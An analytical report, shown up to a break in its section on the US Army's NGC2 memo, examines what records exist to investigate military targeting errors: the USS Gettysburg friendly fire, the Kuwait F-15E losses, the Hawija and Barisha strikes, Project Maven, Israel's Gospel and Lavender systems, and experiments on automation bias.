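The second crew had seen the explosion. The pilot lit the afterburners to outrun the missile and told his weapons officer to "give it one more second" before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the gap at about 100 feet. No one on the ship called off the missile in time. The escape seems to have depended on the pilot's acceleration and the missile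 running out of energy, but how much each contributed is unclear from the published accounts.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

At 23:25, the lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, on something the display had previously shown as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." So within about a minute of the first launch, a screen in the strike group showed the correct identification and the aircrew had reported the error. The staff's battle watch captain still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

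Most of that delay came too late to affect the second jet, because Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators nevertheless concluded the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told the outlet that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, and that their superiors must override them if an order could be wrong or dangerous.

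Under this arrangement, a log can record Hodges's decision to fire. But his superiors took part by not objecting, which leaves no record of whether they had looked at the track and agreed or had not looked at all.

### Faults in the ship and faults in the crew

Investigators found Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. Information can be available on a ship without being on the captain's display, and the accounts in the military press do not describe what his display showed.

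The findings about software have outside support. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Their statements make it hard to dismiss the crew's complaints as excuses, but do not establish that the fault hid these two aircraft that night. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial blog account from before the report's release, claims that CEC was down and that an operator correctly identified the jet, but the identification got stuck in the computer system. If that is true, at least one person who might seem careless had done the job properly. Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim, though the ship's console logs could probably settle it.

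Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, and one strike group official said that he would have liked a joint exercise "longer than two days". Investigators also faulted a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. According to Breaking Defense, they criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Such over-reliance is known as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although part of the crew's mistake was to trust a system that had stopped producing output.

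Much of the report is blacked out, so outside readers cannot check which findings are backed by records. The list of IFF faults comes from what "multiple watchstanders stated". The aircrew's account comes from interviews and from social media posts that the investigators verified. The investigators found that the crew had shared their story because they were upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem. The times of the Link 16 outage and the gap of nearly five minutes without a cease-fire probably come from logs or recorded voice circuits, since few people could remember such things to the minute.

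The public summary also covers less than the investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little joint training, too little backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It mentions neither IFF nor Link 16. Someone who read only that page would think the failure was purely human and would not learn that the Navy was repairing the software across its fleet.

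The Navy withheld the names of those it disciplined and the punishments they received. The reason for the captain's departure is also unclear. Marine Corps Times writes that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not say whether his departure was for cause.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026

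On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles. Within days, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed sources, that a single jet had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

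Neither government appears to have published an inquiry by early December 2026, so it is not publicly known whether the two countries have shared records, as Britain and the United States did over the Tornado. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service listed the jets as friendly-fire losses in September, but the listing does not explain the cause. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, still called the incident "apparent" friendly fire in December. If the fighter account is right, a full reconstruction would need recordings from the Kuwaiti jet and its controllers' voice circuits, as well as American data on the F-15Es' transponders and the tracks exchanged between the allies' networks. No published account identifies any AI in the decision chain, although New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait* presented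 the case as a warning about AI systems. The pilot in the fighter account, who fired three missiles at aircraft he had misidentified, would not have needed AI to do so.

The United States lost another jet, an F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command as attributing the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". In that case, American investigators should at least hold the records from both aircraft.

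## Airstrikes at Hawija in 2015 and Barisha in 2019

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State (ISIS) was building car bombs. The explosives stored there also went off, and at least 70 civilians died. The strike took place two years before Project Maven began, and no account of it mentions AI. Even so, the public did not learn for four years that the Dutch had dropped the bombs, and an official inquiry finished without a video that two Dutch air bases had held all along.

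In October 2019, American aircraft hit a van near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two men and maiming a third. Maven's software had reportedly detected the van, but its role became public only in 2026.

### Who chose the target at Hawija, and who approved it

The fullest Dutch account comes from a government-appointed inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), usually called the Sorgdrager commission after its chair, Winnie Sorgdrager. It published its report in January 2025 and an addendum a year later.

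The United States supplied the intelligence for the Hawija strike. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) explains that the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance developed targets and passed them to other countries in the coalition against ISIS to attack. According to Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the coalition task force's commander approved the factory as a target and ordered an expedited strike. His headquarters asked for the factory to be added to the target list on 30 May, three days before the attack. The coalition's air operations centre in Qatar then assembled the target pack.

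The Netherlands could refuse a strike through its "red card holder", a Dutch officer in Qatar who judged whether each Dutch strike complied with the law of war and with Dutch rules. He had neither an intelligence officer nor a lawyer with him, although the Americans expected their partners to bring both. In October 2014, a Dutch officer there wrote about another strike that he had to trust the collateral damage calculations because he was not allowed to see them. Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence about the problem that month. Fixing it would have taken dozens of extra staff and up to a year, and the cabinet had already capped the size of the mission.

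According to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the Dutch agreed to the strike after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. Dutch staff had the attack moved from 21:00 to midnight, which the Sorgdrager commission considered careful. But people, including refugees, lived as well as worked in the industrial zone, so the later hour could not protect those who slept there. The commission thought both militaries should have known this. Its main finding was that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives in the sheds. It also found that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by attacking so close to homes with limited intelligence.

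A perfect log of the Dutch decision would have recorded who gave permission and when, but reviewers could not have used it to judge whether the permission was well founded. The evidence was in American systems that the Dutch officer could not access.

### The form that said no

The Dutch detachment commander in Jordan suspected almost at once that civilians had died, and phoned the defence ministry within hours. But according to Just Security, he ticked "no" for suspected civilian harm on his after-action report because he had seen no "hard evidence". Dutch prosecutors use this form to decide whether to investigate. The ministry did not tell them about the casualties until eight months later.

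By 5 June, American reviewers had provisionally assessed the reports of civilian casualties as credible. Central Command's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), a summary of a fuller investigation, concluded in September that civilian casualties were probable and that the strike had been lawful. It lists 136 buildings as destroyed and another 127 as severely damaged. The Dutch received the full investigation in January 2016, after repeated requests.

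The Sorgdrager commission concluded that the commander should have reported his suspicion. A separate inquiry cleared him, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's letter to parliament, *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026). The inquiry's three outside members read more than 500 after-action forms from 2014 to 2016 and found only one that mentioned suspected civilian casualties. Commanders had consistently reported only what they or a coalition partner had observed. This is a fair defence of the commander, but it makes the form almost useless as a record, because a prosecutor learns very little from a "no" when nearly every commander ticked it.

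### The video that nobody could find

On the morning after the attack, another Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. The Sorgdrager commission knew about the flight from a 2016 internal ministry memo and began asking for the video in early 2021. Airmen at Volkel air base told the commission that no such flight had taken place. From October 2021, a list that the ministry helped maintain marked the material as "present (classified)". In November 2022, the ministry wrote that staff had judged the video irrelevant and that the next day's data had overwritten it.

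The commission also struggled to get the rest of the mission archive. The ministry said it was at the defence archive in Rijswijk, and later at the military history institute, but neither had ever received it. In October 2022, the commission received a USB stick that displayed only strings of digits. Four months later, it received a DVD containing fire-brigade instructions and purchase orders but nothing specific about the bombing. Military intelligence refused one request outright.

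The commission relied mainly on the American damage assessment to understand what the bombs had done. The ministry told the commission that the remaining images came from American drones and that the Netherlands did not have them, though the Dutch archive held at least one American drone clip. The United States has released parts of its own investigation under freedom of information law, but whole runs of pages in Central Command's exhibits are blacked out.

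The ministry located the video on 26 March 2025, two months after the commission had reported and two days after the newspaper de Volkskrant had questioned the overwriting story. The defence minister appointed a second inquiry, which followed the file from one storage system to the next. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) found that the detachment had stored it in the folder for the attack flight of 2 June. A search under 3 June, the day of filming, therefore found nothing. The video came close to the Sorgdrager commission several times:

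| Date | Where the video was | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | In a mission folder available in the Volkel briefing room that the commission visited | Staff gave the commission only an edited clip |
| Summer 2022 | Leeuwarden air base | The ministry asked for everything except the weapon video, which it already had, and the base left out the whole video folder |
| Early 2023 | On the screen of an official compiling a list of Dutch strikes | He did not know that the commission had asked for it |
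| February 2024 | In a folder that the ministry's new Hawija official could open remotely | He did not know that anyone was looking for it |
| November 2024 | In the central defence archive, in searchable form | Nobody told the commission |

The false statement that the video had been overwritten seems to have come from the misunderstanding in 2022. Operations staff had asked Leeuwarden for the video, not received it and concluded that it no longer existed.

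The edited clip given to the Sorgdrager commission contained 26 seconds of the missing video. The ministry showed the same clip to four successive defence ministers between 2015 and 2025, and nobody recognised that the footage came from the missing video. The commission believes that staff made the clip to publicise a successful attack. The clip left out the damage to the surrounding residential districts.

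The two commissions disagree about blame. Sorgdrager concluded that officials and soldiers had obstructed the search for the truth and been unwilling to help. The Brouwer commission found no sign of deliberate withholding and blamed misfiling, confused terminology and staff changes. The file data support Brouwer's finding on intent, because people hiding a video would probably not leave copies at two air bases and send another to the central archive. But Brouwer also found that nobody had ever forwarded the Sorgdrager commission's requests to either base, which supports Sorgdrager's complaint about effort. Someone at Volkel opened the video's folder on 9 March 2023, but Brouwer could not establish who or why.

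They also disagree about whether the ministry in The Hague had the video in June 2015. The deputy chief of defence told Sorgdrager he had seen it there, and a staff officer was almost certain he had too. Brouwer's search of the ministry's systems ruled out the full video but not short excerpts, so both men may have seen excerpts and remembered them as the full video. Their exact words are hard to check now because the Sorgdrager commission, following its own protocol, destroyed its approved interview records four weeks after publication, about a month before the video turned up.

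After seeing the video, the commission criticized officers and ministers more strongly over what they must have known. Its main finding, about the missed explosives, stayed the same because pictures of the damage could not show why analysts had overlooked the explosives.

### The van near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the house of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who blew himself up. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was a few hundred yards away. He told NPR (2023) that two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving him home from work at an olive press, and that the shortest route to his village passed through Barisha. None of them knew that al-Baghdadi or American troops were nearby. Airstrikes hit their van, and the three men fled. Both of his friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

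General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards the troops. The military also claimed that secondary explosions showed there were weapons on board. According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), a pilot thought he saw explosions from the van and fired a rocket at the men as they ran, but military reviewers later could not confirm what had caused the explosions. Common Dreams calls the weapons claim "untrue", which goes further than NPR's description of the document. Larry Lewis, an expert NPR consulted, called the attack a misidentification of civilians as a threat.

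The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim. NPR found no record that anyone from the military had contacted him, and Barakat says nobody did. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the results, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

In her 2026 book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson disclosed Maven's role. According to Shabibi's summary of her account, most American surveillance was aimed at al-Baghdadi's compound, and Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

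Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which seems too strong. By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was judging the people in it to be hostile. Nothing in the account attributes that judgment to Maven. The detection may still have been a necessary cause, if nobody would otherwise have noticed the van in time to attack it. To find out, an investigator would need the time of the detection, the label on the screen, and whatever the operator told the ground commander. It is not publicly known whether the officials who rejected Barakat's claim examined any of this.

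### Maven in Somalia

Manson also reported that Maven went into use in December 2017 in Iraq, in Syria and at Baledogle, a base in Somalia that housed US special forces. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, used the December 2017 date to examine Maven's effect there and published the result with The Intercept in November 2026. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm rose with the introduction of AI and that the analysis found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. He says this challenges advocates' claim that AI makes targeting more accurate.

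The rise in harm is weak evidence against Maven. The number of US strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with Maven to strikes without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the United States then carried out more strikes there.

This could mislead. Suppose 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in one year, and 50 strikes kill 25 a few years later. Deaths have more than doubled, but the rate is still one death for every two strikes. Suppose also that Maven contributed to five of those 50 strikes and halved the civilian deaths in them. It would have saved about one life, too few to show up in the annual total. If it had instead doubled the deaths in those five strikes, it would have added two or three, and outsiders would probably not have noticed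 that either.

Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that nobody has shown a reduction in harm, still holds despite these objections. Advocates of Maven who say it has spared civilians are making a claim about particular strikes, and only the military has the records to test that claim.

### Asking whether AI was involved

The military may not always be able to answer that question. In February 2024, a US missile killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in al-Qaim, Iraq, on a night when the United States attacked 85 targets. Later that month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets for that night's strikes. The military eventually acknowledged the death and sent al-Rawi's family a two-line letter of condolence.

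The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a joint investigation with Airwars, presented Central Command with the claim that AI had assisted the strike. The command replied that it had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85". It added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, took this to mean that the military does not keep a record of its targeting assessments. But Central Command reported on the vetting, so it evidently had some record of it. The reply may mean only that it could not connect that record to Maven's output, or could not tell which strikes Moore had meant. Either way, al-Rawi's family cannot find out whether an algorithm picked out the target.

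### What the survivors could find out

The records of the Hawija strike were split between the United States, which had the intelligence and the damage estimate, and the Netherlands, which had the cockpit video and the after-action form. At Barisha, the United States planned the raid, flew the aircraft, ran the software and judged the complaint, so it could not blame an ally for missing documents.

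People in Hawija did not learn for four years which country had bombed them, and the video took almost ten years to surface. Barakat knew within days who had attacked him, but the public did not learn that software had been involved until more than six years after the attack.

Political pressure achieved more in the Netherlands. Parliament forced an inquiry, and in January 2026 the defence minister apologised in person in Hawija. The government denies liability and has funded community projects instead of compensating individuals. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that eleven Iraqis were suing the Dutch state. In July 2022, the state refused to give the claimants its damage assessments, arguing that they were irrelevant to the legal question and that disclosure could strain relations with allies.

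The Sorgdrager commission could keep asking for the video because an old memo mentioned the flight. For Barisha, NPR requested messages about an approaching "van" and its "hostile intent", but at the time it had no publicly known reason to request Maven's detection logs too.

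## The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza since 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The Israeli military responded with a bombing campaign in Gaza, soon ran out of prepared targets, and turned to software to find more. The military acknowledges two of the programs, the Gospel and Lavender, so outsiders know that software played a part, which they could only guess at for years in the case of Barisha. The dispute is about how carefully people checked the software's suggestions before approving strikes.

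*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, made the best-known allegations. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software during the war. In December 2024, the Washington Post published its own investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Many of these people also stayed anonymous, and describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

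### From a score to a strike

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches satellite images, intercepted communications and other data, and suggests the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and buildings that militants may be using. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. According to the NZ Herald article, the former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, which produced 100 a day. In November 2023, the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

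+972 Magazine reports that Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it searches for people with similar traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to flag other civilians with similar communication patterns.

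Where's Daddy tracks people on a list and alerts a targeting officer when one of them arrives at their family house. Other software links each person to the house.

The sources described a sequence for junior militants in which these outputs together led to a single strike. A mistake could occur at any step, and each step would leave a separate record or none at all.

| Step | A possible error | What an investigator would need |
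|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates a man above the threshold | He is a police officer, or has the same name as a militant | The score, the features behind it, the software version and that day's threshold |
| An officer checks the rating | The officer confirms only that the target is male | What the officer opened, and the reason for approving |
| Software links the man to a house | His family has moved | The source and date of the address |
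| Where's Daddy sends an alert | His son is carrying his phone | The phone number, its location and the time |
| Software estimates the civilians inside | Relatives are sheltering there with their phones off | The estimate, its inputs and the permitted number of deaths |
| An aircraft bombs the house | He has left since the alert | The time from alert to impact, and any last check |

+972 Magazine reports that officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time. Human Rights Watch (2024) questions whether phone location data alone is accurate enough for a targeted strike.

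The reported 10% error rate therefore applies only to the first row of the table. Suppose Lavender rates 90% of the men correctly, 95% of alerts follow the right person, and 95% of those people are still at home when the bomb lands. If the errors are independent, about 81% of strikes would hit a house with a militant in it. Both 95% figures are invented, and some errors probably overlap, since a phone passed to a relative could cause both a wrong rating and a wrong alert.

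The two investigations also describe the Gospel differently. +972 Magazine presents it as Lavender's counterpart for buildings, while the NZ Herald article describes it as an umbrella system that collected estimates from many algorithms. So, as with Maven, the name alone might not identify the algorithm that produced a target.

### Where the numbers come from

Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000 marked people. One of them, a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B., said it was a peak and that the total changed with the threshold. He said that on days when targets ran short, the military attacked people with lower ratings. Nobody has said how many of the marked people the military attacked.

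The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each junior target, checking that the person was a man, and did dozens a day. Permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the likely civilian deaths. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The 10% error rate comes from an internal test. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved sweeping use of the lists, according to the sources. If the sample was 300 people, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% because of sampling error alone. The rate may also have been different on days with a lower threshold, when the evidence against the added people would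 have been weaker. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% to get 3,700 misidentified people is unreliable because the total and the error rate may belong to different thresholds.

The sources also disagree about timing. An officer called E. said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would be mostly before the sweeping approval. Another said the tracking lists grew a few weeks into the war to include everyone Lavender had marked. Dated copies of the lists and the strike orders could settle this.

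The NZ Herald article gives a much wider range of checking times, from three minutes to five hours. It reports that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction fell from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no confirmation, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

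At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five hours per name, the roughly 300 soldiers at the military's target centre would each have needed more than 600 hours, even if they did nothing else. Neither investigation establishes which end of this range was typical.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect" and cites the Washington Post. This goes further than the Post's reporting, which supports the claim that such brief checks happened but suggests that they were not universal.

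### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a description of its procedures, which it last updated in October 2026. It says it is "completely false" that its software autonomously selects targets or that it uses the software unlawfully. Under these procedures, an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

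According to the Israeli military, Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and a person's presence in it cannot be the only basis for an attack. Military spokesman Nadav Shoshani, quoted by Space War, also said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of the process.

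Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. But they conflict over whether an independent examination was required during the first weeks of the war. The IDF's description dates from June 2024, and the IDF says in it that commanders review and update the underlying procedure as needed. An investigator would want the version in force in October 2023 and any temporary orders that changed it.

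The description does not mention ratings or thresholds, though three people told the Washington Post that Lavender gave scores. It also does not mention logs, audits or any other way to check that analysts follow the procedure. An officer could technically satisfy the ban on using Lavender as the "sole basis" for an attack by confirming that a voice was male. The requirement of an independent examination is much stronger, but only if someone can tell afterwards whether it took place.

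### What a logged approval proves

The approval software might record only a target number, an officer's account name, the word "approved" and the time. That entry would be the same whether the officer approved after an analyst had studied the intelligence, as the IDF describes, or after listening to a voice for 20 seconds, as B. describes.

The line is still good evidence that someone using that account permitted the strike at that time, which counts against the idea that software acted alone and gives an investigator a name to start with. But it records only a click, and provides almost no evidence of whether the person examined the basis for the target. Whether the officer is legally responsible is a separate matter.

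A record of the time spent on each approval would help show whether the officer examined the target. If an officer approved 40 targets at 20-second intervals, it would be hard to believe that the officer examined each one. But an analyst could have spent hours on a target in another system before the officer quickly approved it, and a long approval time could mean that the officer left the page open while doing something else.

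Knowing which material the officer opened would also help. The NZ Herald article reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, so a log of those clicks might exist. An officer who never opened the information probably did not examine it, unless a colleague had printed it or explained it aloud. Even if the officer opened it, they may not have read it, and careful reading would add little if the file contained only the data the software had used to make its prediction.

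The rejection rate may be the most useful figure, but interpreting it requires an independent estimate of how many targets were wrong. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. An officer who rejects nobody has missed all 100. An officer who rejects 100 people looks much better, but if the choices were random, only about ten of those rejected would be civilians and the other 90 civilians would stay on the list. A low rejection rate could also mean that analysts had already removed the doubtful cases.

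None of these records would show what the approving officer was never given. According to the NZ Herald article, senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish findings made by algorithms from those made by people, and one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. A commander who does not know that a finding came from a machine cannot give it extra scrutiny. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can also narrow the options before a commander is aware that anyone has made a choice, and an approval log would not list the options already removed.

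Some important decisions may not look like approvals. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Lowering the threshold would be another example. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) uses the Israeli case to challenge the assumption that these systems merely assist human decisions.

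### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Without such records, people who claim that officers rubber-stamped Lavender's output often cite automation bias as support. Psychologists and political scientists can test for this bias because they know which advice is wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person looked at ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

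People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. But some of the advice was correct, so some changes may have fixed mistakes, and these rates do not measure how often people followed bad advice.

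Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to get the answer right, the cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

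Those percentages seem to understate the problem, because the 516 cadet trials in the analysis almost exactly match the number of easy rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519). When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the cadets still did much better, with an estimate of 8.3% compared with 18.2% for civilians.

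The paper also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", meaning that they rejected correct advice, in about 45% of trials. If the trials include all the easy rounds, many of these people were probably right from the start and had nothing to change. The paper concedes that it cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

The evidence from serving personnel weighs against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when many civilians were likely to die. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced this aversion.

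Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, but more detailed information removed the gap. He calls it a single study "with clear limitations".

This finding challenges the assumption that soldiers defer to machines. But the experiment compares two sources of advice, and a preference for one does not show that participants examined either properly. If, hypothetically, they approved 95% of targets from human analysts and 90% from software, the result would count as aversion to the algorithm, even though they approved nearly everything. The effect also depends on knowing the source of the advice, and the commanders who read those unlabelled intelligence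 reports did not know it.

American evidence on senior officers is about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI systems with different combinations of features. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, and operated under some human control and international oversight. This is evidence against blind trust, but officers who give sensible answers in a survey can still approve targets too quickly during a night shift.

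None of these experiments reproduces the conditions the Israeli officers described. Participants did not face superiors shouting for more targets, had not just lost friends, and did not repeat the task dozens of times a day for weeks. The aircraft task also had a visible correct answer, whereas nobody can see from a voice or a phone record whether a man belongs to an armed group. Experience might make officers more alert to the software's mistakes, or weeks without an obvious error might make them less alert.

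According to Kahn and colleagues, if an organisation instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with its procedures rather than the individual's psychology. +972 Magazine's sources said they were essentially told to treat Lavender's output as an order. If that is true, their brief checks are poor evidence of automation bias, and an investigator should look for the instruction before examining the officers' habits.

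### The military's fact-finding mechanism

The Israeli military created its General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism in 2014. Officers from outside the chain of command gather material about an incident and give their findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The military told Fortune (2024) that it examines and investigates "exceptional incidents".

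The mechanism can work quickly. It reported within days of the Israeli drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024, and the military dismissed two officers. Israeli investigators have also examined what the people involved saw on their screens. A military investigation into a 2014 attack that killed four children on a Gaza beach attributed the misidentification to a misreading of drone images.

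With Lavender, an inquiry into one "exceptional" strike could find that an officer had followed the procedure, approved a man with a high enough rating and stayed within the permitted number of civilian deaths. It might then treat the death of a misidentified man as a regrettable error, though the cause could be a threshold or a set of training data that affected thousands of other ratings. To find such a cause, investigators would have to compare many strikes, including ones that nobody had reported as exceptional.

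They would also need the software's records. In its description of its tools, the IDF does not explain whether the mechanism can obtain Lavender's ratings, the threshold on a given day or the alerts from a tracking program, or how long it keeps these records. It does say that it regularly updates the Lavender database. If the updates overwrite older entries, an investigator who looks up a dead man's file will see the current entry, which may differ from what the officer saw in October 2023.

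## The US Army's 2025 memo on missing user logs

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the US Army's information office, wrote an internal memo about the prototype of a new battlefield platform called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Chiulli warned that the Army could not see what the platform's users were doing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Israeli military still has Lavender's old ratings, but early NGC2 apparently never recorded users' actions at all, so an investigator would have had no such records to examine.

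No public account connects NGC2 with a mistaken strike. But soldiers were already using it to fire artillery on practice ranges that month, and the Army hopes to give it to 11 divisions and four corps by 2032.

### How NGC2 joins software from many companies

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes NGC2 as four layers. The application layer contains the tools and the map that soldiers use. The data layer gives those applications a common source of information, partly through AI services. Both sit above an infrastructure layer of servers and cloud computing and a transport layer of radios and satellite links.

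Applications take data from the shared layer and publish results back to it, so a company can add an application without linking it separately to every other one. The same design can spread one application's error to all the others.

Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, led the team behind the first prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. The U.S. Army announced the award in July 2025, seven weeks before the memo, in *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Lockheed Martin built a second prototype for another division. By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Anduril's Lattice software, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

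### What Chiulli found

The Reuters story *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) quotes the memo's central complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

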